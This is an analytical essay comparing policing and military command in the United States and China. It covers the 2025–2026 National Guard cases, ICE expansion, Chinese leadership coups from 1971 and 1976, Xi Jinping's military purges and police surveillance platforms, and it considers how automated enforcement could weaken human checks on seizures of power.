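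Non-citizens have much less protection than citizens. Immigration officers can arrest them on warrants that no judge has signed, and the immigration judges who hear their cases work for the Justice Department. A detained person can ask a federal court for release, but in 1999 the Supreme Court held that people in the country unlawfully generally cannot fight deportation by arguing that the government singled them out for their politics. A president with a list of opponents and a platform like ICE's would find the non-citizens on it easiest to remove.

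## Divided policing in the United States and a single security hierarchy in China

A president with a list of opponents still needs officers to arrest them. In the United States most police answer to states, counties and cities, so a plotter would have to win over or sideline many separate commanders, some of whom would raise the alarm. China's soldiers and police belong to one hierarchy under the Communist Party. Outsiders could seize very little of that hierarchy, but whoever took over the top would control nearly all of it. Few published works compare the two systems in this way, so this comparison is largely inferred from how each is organised.

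### Who commands American police and soldiers

The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, including federal ones. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Census of State and Local Law Enforcement Agencies, 2018* (2022) counted 17,541 state and local agencies with 787,565 full-time officers. Most local police officers work for a small share of these agencies. In 2020, the 684 largest local departments employed 62% of full-time local officers, while almost half of local departments had fewer than ten officers, according to a federal report quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Law Enforcement Personnel in the US*.

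Under the Supreme Court's 1997 ruling in Printz v. United States, the president cannot order state and local police to carry out a federal programme. Many states and cities cooperate with federal agencies, but they can decline.

Governors also command the National Guard, a force of mostly part-time soldiers, unless the president takes it over. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use federal troops to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress has expressly allowed it. The main exception, the Insurrection Act of 1807, lets the president send troops to a state that asks for help, or to one that objects if he judges that unrest is obstructing federal law. In 1827 the Supreme Court held, under an earlier militia law, that only the president could make this kind of judgement.

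### The troop deployments of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, after protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, Trump took 4,000 California National Guard soldiers out of Governor Gavin Newsom's command. He relied on Section 12406 of Title 10 rather than the Insurrection Act. Section 12406 applies when there is an invasion, when there is a rebellion or the danger of one, or when the president is "unable with the regular forces" to execute the laws. A district judge quickly blocked the deployment, but three judges of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals let it continue and held that courts owed the president great deference. When Trump sent troops to Portland that autumn, another panel relied on that decision, and partly on data that the Justice Department later admitted was false, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026).

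In Trump v. Illinois, the Supreme Court voted 6–3 on 23 December 2025 to leave in force a judge's 9 October order blocking the National Guard deployment in Chicago (Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025)). The decision depended on the meaning of "regular forces". The government argued that the phrase meant federal officers such as immigration agents, whom protesters had obstructed. The Court concluded that it probably means the regular military, as the law professor Jack Goldsmith (2025) explains in *Thoughts on the Interim Order in Trump v. Illinois*. A president would therefore have to show that even the army could not enforce the law. The army may enforce the law only where a statute permits it, and Trump had not named one.

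This order was only interim, but as a result the remaining federalised troops were told to leave Los Angeles the same month. On 23 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit reversed its earlier position and ruled 2–1 that the Los Angeles deployment had been unlawful. The majority, which included a Trump nominee, defined a rebellion as a violent, armed, organised and open uprising against the government as a whole. It rejected the Justice Department's broader definitions because they would have let a president call out troops against almost any resistance, including peaceful protest. The dissenting judge, also a Trump nominee, thought the court should not have ruled, because the administration wanted to withdraw its appeal. The decision binds later panels in the western states the court covers. Somin (2026) stresses in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles* that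 the decision leaves the president only limited deference.

The courts restrained the president, and he complied, but Guard soldiers had spent about six months in Los Angeles by then. The ruling that the deployment was unlawful came 16 months after they arrived. Governors' command of the Guard was weak protection by itself, since California's soldiers followed the president's orders even though Governor Newsom objected and sued. The protection came from judges, who acted quickly in Chicago but slowly in Los Angeles.

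The Illinois order may also make the Insurrection Act more attractive. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the outcome, warned that the ruling could lead presidents to use the regular military more than the Guard. No president has invoked the Act since the Los Angeles riots of 1992. Trump has threatened several times to do so, most recently over Minneapolis in January 2026, after an immigration officer killed an American citizen there. In October he would not rule out invoking it around the midterm elections (Mancini, 2026, *President Trump Not Ruling Out Invoking the Insurrection Act Around the Midterms*).

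Federal law forbids sending troops to polling places, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said there were "no plans" to do so. Former military lawyers nevertheless wrote guidance to help National Guard commanders judge whether an order was legal. A retired admiral advised mayors to hold daily press conferences during unrest to say that the courts and police were working, so that a president would find it harder to claim otherwise (Lonsdorf 2026, *Ex-national security officials work with locals on worst-case scenarios for midterms*).

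Washington, D.C., has no governor who could object to a Guard deployment. The president always commands its Guard, and a 1973 law lets him use the city's police for up to 30 days in an emergency. Trump deployed the Guard and used this law in August 2025. UA.News' *US court rules Trump's California National Guard deployment unlawful* reports that the Guard was still there in October 2026. A self-coup against Congress would take place in Washington, where federalism offers the least protection, and Congress's own police force could not hold off soldiers.

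### The growth of federal immigration enforcement

A president who cannot easily use soldiers can still build up federal police. The immigration agency ICE has grown fastest, by hiring and by deputising state and local officers under agreements authorised by section 287(g) of immigration law.

| Measure | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ICE employees | 29,000, up about 8,000 since January 2025 | July 2026 |
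| ICE deportation officers | 11,600 | October 2026 |
| Deputised state and local officers (estimate) | 26,000 to 33,000 | October 2026 |
| 287(g) agreements | 2,836, up from 135 before January 2025 | 1 December 2026 |
| Immigration arrests | More than 491,000 | Fiscal year 2026 |
| Uncommitted money at ICE and the border agency | $152 billion | End of June 2026 |

The staffing total comes from *ICE Plans 5,000 New Hires to Help With Deportation Drive* (Berzon and Aleaziz, 2026), and the arrest figures come from *ICE deportations and arrests hit record high* (CBS News, 2026). The estimate of deputised officers comes from *Force Multiplied* (Silveira and Rose, 2026), a report by FWD.us, which campaigns against the programme.

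Congress has funded this years in advance. The 2025 budget law gave ICE $74.85 billion to spend by 2029, according to a summary by the Democratic congresswoman Underwood (2025). A second law, which the House passed by 214 votes to 212 in June 2026, added $38 billion (Associated Press' *Trump signs bill giving nearly $70B to his immigration enforcement agenda* (2026)). ICE's regular budget had been about $10 billion a year. Much of the money remains unspent, according to budget data published by Democrats on the Senate Budget Committee (2026). The June law also gave the homeland security secretary about $2.5 billion with no set purpose (the Brennan Center's *ICE and Customs and Border Protection Budgets to Exceed $200 Billion* (2026)).

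These laws weaken Congress's power over money, because the Constitution's two-year limit on funding applies to the army and not to police. The Democrats who take control in January cannot cut off ICE's money by refusing to vote for new funds. They would have to pass a law taking back money it already has, and Trump could veto it.

ICE has had more trouble getting staff than money. It planned to hire another 5,000 people by the end of 2026, but in September nearly 7,500 earlier recruits were still waiting for full background checks, and ICE had already removed hundreds of others. In December an internal watchdog found that the Department of Homeland Security had hired and trained deportation officers too quickly (Associated Press' *Trump's ICE hiring surge came with cuts to officer training, watchdog finds* (2026)).

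Deputised officers fill part of the gap. Under the most common kind of agreement, a local officer can question a driver about immigration status during an ordinary traffic stop and hand the person over to ICE. By law, the officer does this under federal direction. The federal government now offers $60,000 a year for each deputised officer. Deputised officers made more than 47,000 immigration arrests between January 2025 and August 2026, about half of them in Texas and Florida, according to NPR's *Partnerships between ICE and local police surge, report finds* (2026). These arrests are a small part of the national total, although ICE does not always record which arrests came through the programme. The share is much larger in some states, such as Wyoming, where deputised officers made 77% of immigration arrests in April 2026.

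Texas and Florida require local agencies to join the federal 287(g) program for immigration enforcement, while Maryland and Maine have restricted cooperation (Stateline, *Federal 287(g) funds for local police enforcement accelerated Trump immigration crackdown*, 2026). Federalism therefore restrains a president mainly in states his opponents govern, and states run by his allies can supply officers he would otherwise have to hire.

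### China's chain of command

Xi Jinping has the final say in the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces. No provincial leader commands a force like a US governor's National Guard.

Until 2018, the Central Military Commission shared control of the People's Armed Police with the cabinet, which acted through the Ministry of Public Security. In practice, provincial and city leaders could call on units stationed in their area. Since 1 January 2018, the commission has commanded the force alone. Local governments can still request help with a riot or a flood, but only from a military chain of command that they do not control. The change made it much harder for a regional party boss to use paramilitary troops for his own ends.

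China has about two million ordinary police officers, and many auxiliaries with fewer powers. Each local bureau answers both to the police bureau above it and to the party committee of its own city or county. The committee has a large say in who runs the bureau, and the local government pays most of its costs. Local governments account for more than four-fifths of China's public security spending, a category that also covers courts, prosecutors and prisons.

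Party bodies called political-legal commissions oversee the police, state security, prosecutors, courts and prisons. There is one at the centre and one for each area at every level down to the county. A commission can settle how police and judges should handle a sensitive case before it reaches a courtroom. Since 2014 the party has moved control of lower courts' budgets and appointments towards the provinces, partly to stop county officials from interfering. That made judges more independent of local officials but not of the party. Chinese courts have no power to review an order of the Central Military Commission, so they could not do what the American courts did in the Guard cases.

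In China, the army and the ordinary police have separate chains of command that meet only in the party leadership, above all in Xi. This separation is a form of coup-proofing, which makes it harder for soldiers, police or officials to act together against a ruler. A police minister who wanted to seize power would need the army's help, and a general would probably need the police at least not to intervene.

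### What a plotter would have to capture

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Regular army | President commands it, but needs legal authority to use it as police | Central Military Commission |
| Force for serious unrest | National Guard, under governors until the president takes it over | People's Armed Police, under the same commission |
| Ordinary police | About 17,500 state and local agencies | One ministry and its local bureaus, under party committees |
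| Courts | Can block a deployment | Work under the party's political-legal commissions |
| Officials who can lawfully refuse | Governors, mayors, sheriffs and judges | Almost none outside the party's own chain |

Divided policing should give more warning of a plot, because the plotter has to approach more commanders. Suppose each commander approached has an independent 1% chance of exposing the plot. Approaching the chiefs of the 684 largest American police departments would almost certainly expose it (1 − 0.99⁶⁸⁴, or 99.9%). Approaching seven commanders, the number of seats on the Central Military Commission at the start of Xi's third term, would expose it about 7% of the time.

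The example understates the risk to a plotter in China. Xi has purged many senior officers since 2023, so a general who hears of a plot has strong reasons to report it before somebody else does. If each officer approached had a 20% chance of reporting the plot, approaching seven would expose it 79% of the time. Xi partly makes up for having few separate commanders by monitoring and intimidating the ones he has.

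The example also overstates the protection that American federalism offers, because police chiefs do not decide independently. Texas gave sheriffs in counties with jails until 1 December 2026 to sign agreements with ICE, and its attorney general can sue those who refuse, so a single state law bound many agencies at once. The number of independent commanders is probably closer to the 50 governors than to the 18,000 chiefs, and about half of the governors belong to the president's party. A president might not need secrecy either. The agreements with ICE multiplied publicly because they were legal, and a warning helps only if people recognise the danger.

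A plotter also needs to control far less than the whole country at first. In China, a few leaders arrested their rivals in 1976 with the help of the leadership's own guard unit, and the rest of the hierarchy followed. An American president might likewise need to control only Washington while everyone else waited. Afterwards, however, state governments, which run elections and command their own police, could refuse to recognise what had happened. Chinese provincial leaders would find it harder to refuse, because they have no separate mandate from voters and the party can remove them.

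### Shared software and disobedient bureaus

One objection is that American policing is more unified than its legal structure suggests, because separate agencies increasingly use the same software. In September 2025, ICE approved a face-scanning app for deputised local officers. *ICE's Task Force Model Grew From 522 to 2,067 Agencies* (Ramm, 2026) reports that the app's photographs, including those of citizens, are all kept for 15 years. Ramm found no report of a local officer using the app and no record of how many agencies have it. Flock's number-plate cameras are a better established example, because local police have informally shared the cameras' data with federal agencies.

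A mayor whose police share data through Flock can still refuse to send officers to a mass arrest, and no federal official can order them there through the software. But a federal team that already knows where someone parks does not need the mayor's officers to find him. Software therefore weakens a city's power to withhold information much more than its power to withhold force. If cities later buy drones or robots that take instructions through one company's platform, software could weaken the power to withhold force just as much.

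The opposite objection applies to China, where local police bureaus often evade orders from Beijing. Their chiefs depend on local officials for money and promotion. When budgets are tight, some bureaus have sent officers to other provinces to seize the assets of private companies, although Beijing has repeatedly told them to stop. Chinese commentators call this "distant-water fishing".

In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou misused the national system of health codes that controlled movement during the pandemic. They turned the codes of more than 1,300 people red, mostly to stop customers of failed rural banks from travelling to protest about their lost savings. The central government had not authorised this, and the city punished five officials after a public outcry.

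These cases show that Beijing struggles to control local police from day to day, but not that the police would resist a new leader. The bureaus disobeyed to make money or avoid embarrassment, and none used its officers against the central leadership. They have tended to act quickly on matters the party treats as urgent. After the protests against pandemic controls in November 2022, for example, police in several cities stopped people and searched their phones. Local evasion would probably not prevent a seizure of power at the top, but it could make the country harder to run afterwards, especially if the new leader's orders cost local governments money.

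### Would automated enforcement weaken each check?

Automated enforcement means coercion by machines that need few or no human officers to carry out an order. It threatens American federalism because the president relies on the states partly for lack of federal officers. State and local police outnumber ICE's deportation officers by about 68 to one, if the 2018 census is still roughly right. The federal government cannot replace them, so it has to persuade, pay or pressure them to cooperate. A federal agency with enough machines could do without their cooperation. Printz v. United States would not prevent this, because it only bars the federal government from ordering state officers to carry out federal law.

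Other legal barriers would also be weaker against machines. The Posse Comitatus Act restricts the armed forces, so it would not apply to a police robot that ICE owned and operated. ICE could probably buy some equipment with money it already has, without a new vote in Congress. It would have to test and maintain the machines, but they would not need the background checks that slowed its hiring. Courts could still rule on how ICE used the machines, but in Los Angeles the courts took months.

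China has fewer checks that AI could remove than the United States does. The main human check is refusal inside the chain of command, which has not always been enough. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army near Beijing, declined to lead his troops against protesters there. The army removed him, a military court later sent him to prison, and his troops went in under other officers. Machines would remove even this source of delay. If the central government controlled them, they would also make it harder for local officials to evade Beijing's orders. If each city bought and ran its own, local officials would gain new means of coercion and might misuse them, as officials in Zhengzhou misused the health codes.

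Automating the police in China would leave an incumbent leader with fewer officers to fear, but anyone who captured the controls would also need the cooperation of fewer people. Control of a central system that could command police machines in every province would give a plotter much more power than control of the police ministry does today, because a minister's orders still pass through thousands of local officials.

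In the United States, the effect would depend mostly on who owned the machines. If states and cities bought their own and alone held the keys that authorise commands and updates, a president would still have to deal with many separate owners. The president could bypass them with a federal fleet, or with local fleets that a supplier or a federal agency could command remotely. Federal grants could push cities to accept such remote command, much as payments for deputised officers have drawn police departments into immigration work.

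## Party factions and the army in Chinese leadership seizures

To seize power in China, a faction would need to capture only the top of the Communist Party's hierarchy. One faction did this in October 1976, four weeks after Mao Zedong died, with a small guard unit and the agreement of a handful of leaders. Xi Jinping has purged so many commanders that a repeat looks very unlikely while he is healthy. But he has named no successor, and his death or illness would make it uncertain whom the guards would obey. AI would probably help a healthy leader more than it would help plotters.

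### The arrest of the Gang of Four

Mao's death left two groups competing for power. One was his widow, Jiang Qing, and her allies Zhang Chunqiao, Yao Wenyuan and Wang Hongwen, whom their opponents called the Gang of Four. They had risen during the Cultural Revolution, the upheaval Mao began in 1966, and had great influence over the press and in Shanghai. Hua Guofeng, the premier, led the other group. He could not safely settle the matter by a vote, because two of the four surviving members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top decision-making body, belonged to the Gang.

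Scharping (2001) describes Hua's side as a coalition of army and party veterans. Hua sent Vice-Premier Li Xiannian to sound out Marshal Ye Jianying, the fourth member of the Standing Committee, whom many generals trusted. Li reportedly stopped at a botanical garden to disguise the trip. Hua's side also needed Wang Dongxing, who headed the party's General Office and had commanded Mao's bodyguards for years. Beijing's party chief, Wu De, helped secure the loyalty of the city's garrison.

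On the afternoon of 6 October, the three men of the Gang were notified of a Standing Committee meeting that evening in Huairen Hall, inside the leaders' compound at Zhongnanhai. According to the 8964 Museum, Hua, Ye and Wang Dongxing arrived first. The Gang's three men then came in one at a time, and each was told he would be held for investigation before guards led him away. Another team arrested Jiang Qing at her home. The guards came from the Central Guard Regiment, then known as Unit 8341, which protected the leadership, so its armed men would have looked normal in the compound.

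The same night, the Politburo sent twelve officials under Geng Biao, a party diplomat, to take over the central radio station, the Xinhua news agency and the *People's Daily*. The Encyclopedia of Anti-Revisionism On-Line, a partisan source, dates the takeover to the next morning. It adds that troops went to two Beijing universities where the Gang had supporters, and that a general took temporary control of Shanghai. The Gang's allies there considered an armed uprising by the city militia but abandoned the idea.

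In Singh's account, coup leaders seize a broadcaster to announce that they have won. Hua's group instead used the media mainly to keep the Gang's supporters from hearing what had happened. It told senior officials privately and did not announce the arrests to the public for about two weeks.

The party approved the arrests afterwards. In the early hours of 7 October, a secret enlarged meeting of the Politburo made Hua acting chairman of both the party and the Central Military Commission, according to *Smashing the Gang of Four*. The full Central Committee confirmed his position and expelled the four in July 1977.

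Hua accused the Gang of trying to usurp power, but *"Smashing the Gang of Four" Revisited* uses memoirs by people who planned the arrests to argue that Hua's side was the usurper. Hua was already premier and the party's first vice-chairman, so he had a better claim to lead than most plotters do. But nothing in the party's rules let him arrest two members of the Standing Committee without a vote. A small group used an armed unit to decide who would rule, so "coup" is a fair description.

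### The death of Lin Biao

Five years earlier, Lin Biao had failed despite having much more formal power over the army. He was the defence minister, and the party's 1969 constitution named him as Mao's successor. He died on 13 September 1971, when the plane carrying him, his wife and his son out of China crashed in Mongolia. The official account is that Lin had plotted to kill Mao and seize power. Its main evidence is a plan called "Project 571", drafted by officers around his son, Lin Liguo, who served in the air force.

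Historians disagree about how much Lin Biao knew about this. Frederick Teiwes and Warren Sun portray him as a passive man who had little wish to rule, and find no firm evidence that he directed a plot. Jin Qiu, whose father commanded the air force and went to prison over the affair, puts most of the responsibility on Lin's wife and son. Investigators produced a handwritten note in which Lin appeared to tell officers to follow his son's instructions, but its authenticity is contested. Historians also disagree about whether he boarded the plane willingly and why it crashed.

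There is less dispute about how the family's plans leaked. Lin's daughter told guards at his seaside residence that her mother and brother were about to take him away. The guards told their superiors, and the report reached Premier Zhou Enlai, who began asking about the plane. Lin's wife learned of his questions, and the family left in a hurry.

The guards made the difference in both cases. In 1971 Lin's allies ran the air force, the navy and much of the general staff, but the soldiers guarding him reported to Wang Dongxing. In 1976 Wang joined the plotters. Mao was also alive in 1971, so any commander who backed Lin would have had to defy Mao. By October 1976 Mao was dead, and nobody else had comparable authority.

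### Guards, rotations and purges under Xi

The guard regiment now belongs to the Central Guard Bureau, which reports to the party's General Office and only nominally to the army. Xi replaced the bureau's chief in 2015, and in 2023 he put a long-standing ally, Cai Qi, in charge of the General Office. Little else about the bureau is public, so the view that Xi controls it firmly is an inference from these appointments.

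Xi also considers loyalty when he appoints and rotates commanders. The political scientist Dan Mattingly analysed more than 10,000 army appointments and found that Xi's rotations favour officers whose ethnic, class and ideological backgrounds make them unlikely to side with protesters, according to *After Xi*, a 2021 Lowy Institute report by McGregor and Blanchette. Rotation also makes it harder for officers to build a personal following in one place.

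The purges have gone furthest at the top. When Xi's third term began in 2022, the Central Military Commission consisted of Xi and six generals, five of whom have since been purged.

| Officer | Post | What happened | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister | Investigated from August 2023 | Suspended death sentence for bribery, to become life without parole |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Suspended in November 2024, expelled in October 2025 | No verdict known |
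| He Weidong | Second-ranked vice-chairman | Expelled on 17 October 2025 | No verdict known |
| Zhang Youxia | First-ranked vice-chairman | Investigation announced in January 2026, expelled in September | Case sent to military prosecutors |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Same dates as Zhang | Case sent to military prosecutors |

When the defence ministry announced the expulsion of He, Miao and seven other senior officers, it accused them of serious breaches of party discipline and job-related crimes involving very large sums. The charges against Zhang and Liu were more political. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reports that investigators found the two had formed "self-serving cliques", been disloyal to the party, helped others get promoted and taken huge bribes. The army's newspaper had already accused them in January of undermining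 Xi's authority, according to Jiang's *China gives suspended death sentences to two former defense ministers* (2026).

None of these published charges alleges a plan to seize power. The accusation of forming cliques suggests that the leadership objected to the generals' personal networks. But Chinese officials often accuse fallen colleagues of this, so it is weak evidence of a plot. The corruption may also be real, since officers who sell promotions gain both money and people who owe them favours. Outsiders cannot tell which concern mattered most.

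Zhang's fall is especially hard to interpret because he had long seemed to be Xi's closest military ally, as The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* points out. A Japanese analysis, HeadTopics' *中共軍トップ5人が粛清、指導体制麻痺で空席が相次ぐ*, reports that Xi has also expelled Zhong Shaojun, an aide since Xi's years as a provincial leader. It argues that Mao and Deng Xiaoping quickly replaced the strongmen they removed, while Xi has left important posts empty. On this reading, Xi cannot find people he trusts, but he could equally be secure enough to leave the posts empty for a while.

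The Central Committee confirmed the expulsions at its October 2026 meeting. The party had expelled 33 members and alternates, 16 of them senior military officials (Soha's *Một vị tướng Trung Quốc bất ngờ thăng tiến chưa từng thấy* (2026)). It had removed "serious dangers" hidden within the military, according to People's Daily's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), which lists 162 full members and 117 alternates as attending. Neil Thomas, who studies Chinese politics, put attendance at 74%, the lowest since Mao's time, according to NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026).

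Only one general, Zhang Shengmin, now sits on the commission with Xi. He joined the Politburo at the October meeting. He spent most of his career as a political officer and then ran the army's anti-corruption investigations, so the commission has no member with much experience commanding operations. Deputies are filling in as chief of the Joint Staff and head of political work.

The purge is still spreading. In November four major generals left the national legislature, which may mean they are under investigation. They had held posts in the navy, the Rocket Force, a provincial command and the People's Armed Police, according to Okezone's *China Luncurkan Fase Baru Kampanye Antikorupsi* (2026). New rules from the commission put loyalty to the party first among the qualities it wants in officers, 許 reports in *中央軍委發文*.

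### When a faction could act

Purges may also give people a reason to plot. McGregor and Blanchette cite Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein's finding that clear succession rules protect dictators from coups because ambitious colleagues can wait their turn. Xi abolished the presidency's term limit in 2018, so his colleagues do not know when their turn will come. He also has reason to stay, since another study they cite found that 41% of autocrats were exiled, jailed or dead within a year of leaving office, compared with 7% of democratic leaders.

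McGregor and Blanchette nevertheless considered a coup against Xi extremely unlikely unless the whole system was in crisis. A plotter would have to recruit officers without alerting security services that Xi controls, and any recruit could change his mind. They thought a severe economic slowdown or repeated failures in foreign crises might weaken the coalition that keeps him in power. Purges since then have removed most of the generals with the standing to lead a plot, so their judgement probably still holds.

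An open challenge would take place in a meeting of the Central Committee, which elects the general secretary and so could in theory replace him by majority vote. In October, when 162 full members attended, 82 votes would have been enough. But members would face the coordination problem that Singh describes among soldiers, and the first to speak could lose everything. Members who expect to lose their seats at the party congress in autumn 2027 would have to act before then, because the new Central Committee would probably owe more to Xi. Xi, who is 73, is "almost certain" to win a fourth term at the congress, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China adopts measures to tighten discipline in Communist Party* (2026).

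If Xi died suddenly, the succession would resemble 1976 much more closely. Formally, the Central Committee would choose a new general secretary from the Standing Committee and decide who ran the Central Military Commission, but McGregor and Blanchette expect the leaders to bargain first and hold the vote afterwards. During the bargaining, whoever controlled the Central Guard Bureau could decide who entered the room. Because of the purges, no general today has the standing with the army that Ye had in 1976. That would make it harder for a faction to win the army's consent and for anyone to restrain commanders who disagreed.

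Xi's incapacity could be more dangerous than his death, because the party has published no procedure for replacing a general secretary or military commission chairman who is alive but cannot govern. The vice-president can take over the presidency, but the presidency has little power. After Stalin's stroke in 1953, Soviet leaders manoeuvred against one another for almost five days while he lay dying. Plotters in Beijing would risk Xi recovering, and his supporters could hide his condition to buy time.

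### What AI would change for a faction

As of December 2026, no public evidence suggests that the Chinese army has machines that could arrest a leader, though it has invested in uncrewed weapons. Chinese troops took rifle-carrying robot dogs to an exercise in Cambodia in 2024, and the army displayed combat drones, uncrewed ground vehicles and four-legged robots at its September 2025 parade in Beijing. These displays don't show how many such machines are in service or how well they work without an operator.

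No published Chinese rule specifies which rank or office approves an attack by an autonomous system. China's 2021 position paper on military AI calls for weapons to remain under human control, and in 2024 Xi agreed with President Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The army normally pairs each commander with a political officer. Requiring approval from both, with an override for the chairman of the Central Military Commission, would fit that practice, but this is an inference.

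If machines could make the arrest, they could replace the trusted unit that plotters need for it. The benefit would be limited, because the plotters of 1976 needed few armed men, and their harder task was to agree among themselves and win over the army. Machines inside Zhongnanhai would presumably belong to the Central Guard Bureau, so a faction without the bureau's support would have to attack from outside. An army commander might do that with drones, without needing willing soldiers, but everyone would know at once. Hua's group needed secrecy so that it could win over the provinces before its opponents could organise.

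A leader could use AI to detect a plot before the plotters act. Li Xiannian's detour in 1976 might have fooled a human watcher. Software that compared car, phone and visitor records could flag two leaders who suddenly began to meet, although senior officials meet all the time and most alerts would be false. McGregor and Blanchette thought in 2021 that top officials could already hardly move or communicate unnoticed, so AI would strengthen an advantage that Xi already has.

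That advantage would last only as long as the leader could act on the warnings. After his death, whoever ran the same system could use it to track rivals and time their arrest. The outcome would also depend on whom the machines obeyed. If developers had trained them to obey Xi personally, it would be unclear who could command them once he died, and a faction might win by being first to reset their authorisation. If they obeyed whoever chaired the Central Military Commission, the meeting that chose the next chairman would also choose the commander of every machine. In 1976 Hua won that post a few hours after the arrests, but he still had to persuade regional commanders to accept him.

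## Surveillance platforms as a power base for China's police and security ministries

China's police, under the Ministry of Public Security and its local bureaus, run the country's largest surveillance platforms and most of the software that could warn Xi of a plot. The smaller Ministry of State Security handles foreign intelligence and counter-espionage. Security officials have reportedly spied on party leaders before, and the best-known suspects all ended up in prison. AI could let a security chief watch his rivals with far fewer helpers, but he would still have no army, and the party's inspectors could still arrest him.

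### How an alert becomes a police visit

Of China's police surveillance platforms, outsiders know most about the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, where, by credible estimates, the authorities have detained up to a million Uyghurs and other Muslims. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the platform's police app in early 2018 and reverse engineered it with help from a Berlin security company for its report *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The researchers could not log in, so they learned how the app worked as of late 2017 but little about the central system behind it.

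The platform collects data from cameras, checkpoints and devices that record the identifiers of nearby phones. Officials add more during home visits, including details such as the colour of a family's car. The system links this data to each person's national identity number and looks for behaviour it treats as abnormal, such as using too much electricity, leaving a registered area without permission or driving a car registered to somebody else. Much of this detection seemed to run on simple if-then rules.

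When someone matches a rule, the system sends an "investigative mission" to a local officer's phone. The officer questions the person or their relatives, may check the person's phone for any of 51 suspect tools, including WhatsApp, and reports whether the person seems suspicious. Supervisors use the same app to score officers on their work. According to a leaked official bulletin, in one week in June 2017 the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, and officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and detained another 706 as criminal suspects.

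The other large systems are less well documented. The table shows how officials designed them, which may differ from how they work.

| Platform | Contents | Who holds the data | Who can search it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Shield, from about 2000 | National police network linking personal records with surveillance | The ministry and local police bureaus | Police, with wider access at higher levels |
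| Police Cloud, from about 2015 | Police files plus travel, hotel and other agencies' records | Mainly provincial police | Mainly police in the province |
| Skynet, from the mid-2000s | City cameras | City and county police | Local police and their superiors |
| Sharp Eyes, from about 2015 | Cameras, especially in villages and small towns | Local governments and police, under party political-legal commissions | Police and local officials; residents could view some cameras in pilot areas |
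| Xinjiang platform, from 2016 | Cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits | Xinjiang's police | Officers and officials with the app; full profiles need a superior's approval |

Local bureaus also commission their own systems. According to the human rights group HRIC (2026), a leak in spring 2026 exposed the "Dynamic Management Platform for Overseas Personnel", built for police in Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing, to track foreigners. DW reports that the researcher who found it had accidentally accessed a demonstration version that contained real data. In 2022 a seller offered records on as many as a billion people, apparently copied from a Shanghai police database. Controls on who can access police data are evidently weaker in practice than on paper.

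### Language models in police work

Chinese police began testing large language models in earnest in 2025. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) describes trials in which police used DeepSeek's models to analyse faces, vehicles and crowds on video, combine case data and write incident reports. Most applications were still pilots, and bureaus mainly used the models to draft documents.

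Camera upgrades may matter more. According to Adevărul's *Revoluție în supraveghere*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times investigation, new cameras let an operator find footage by typing a description such as "woman with a red hat", while earlier versions needed a picture to search with. One tender in Sichuan province set aside about $132,000 for 175 smart cameras, or roughly $750 each. Many authorities save money by keeping their old cameras and replacing only the servers that process the images.

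Companies and inventors promise much more, though patents and sales pitches are weak evidence that police use these systems, let alone that they work. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that exhibitors at a Beijing police fair in June 2026 claimed their cameras could measure a suspect's vital signs and "core motivation". A director at the speech-recognition company iFlytek said its software could infer that a caller was describing a crime indirectly (quoted in The New York Times' *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream*). China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes patents for systems that would combine camera footage, social media posts and social services reports to give police early warning of trouble.

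There is some evidence that automated monitoring is weakest in some of the languages the authorities most want to monitor. In *The Role of AI in Enforcing China's Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez tested commercial models and found that they would still write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian when asked, though the police may have better models.

Surveillance platforms matter to a faction mainly because a police chief who wanted to know whom a rival had met might now need only one trusted analyst. No public source shows the platforms being used this way against party officials.

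### Chongqing and the tapped telephone

Bo Xilai, the party chief of Chongqing, was a contender for the Politburo Standing Committee in 2012. His police chief, Wang Lijun, built a bugging system that covered telephones and the internet, officially to fight organised crime. *Ousted Chinese Leader Is Said to Have Spied on Other Top Officials* (Ansfield and Johnson, 2012), a New York Times investigation, reported that the system was also used to spy on the country's leaders. In August 2011, special devices detected a tap on a call between President Hu Jintao and Ma Wen, the minister of supervision, who was visiting Chongqing.

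Nearly a dozen people with party ties anonymously confirmed the wiretapping. The claim that Bo tried to tap almost every senior leader who visited is weaker because it came from one analyst, who attributed it to an army colonel. Ansfield and Johnson also heard that Wang had tapped Bo and his wife, who would have had little protection against a police chief with such broad wiretapping powers.

Beijing sent investigators after Wang, who then complained to the party's discipline commission that Bo had ordered the tapping of central leaders. In February 2012 he fled to the American consulate in Chengdu, where he spoke mostly about the murder of the British businessman Neil Heywood by Bo's wife. That September, a court sentenced Wang to 15 years in prison for crimes that included using surveillance without approval or with forged approvals. Radio Free Asia's *Top Cop 'Covered Up' Murder* (2012)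 reported that charge from his trial. The published case did not name Hu or any other central leader as a target.

The tapping did not come up at Bo's trial in 2013 either. An official had told Ansfield and Johnson a year earlier that the party would find the subject too damaging to make public, so its absence is weak evidence that the story is false. But the story still relies on anonymous sources.

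### Zhou Yongkang and Sun Lijun

Zhou Yongkang had a much stronger position than Wang. He was minister of public security from 2002 to 2007, then sat on the Standing Committee until 2012 while running the central political-legal commission. In 2015, after a closed trial, a court convicted him of bribery, abuse of power and leaking state secrets to a fortune-teller, and sentenced him to life in prison.

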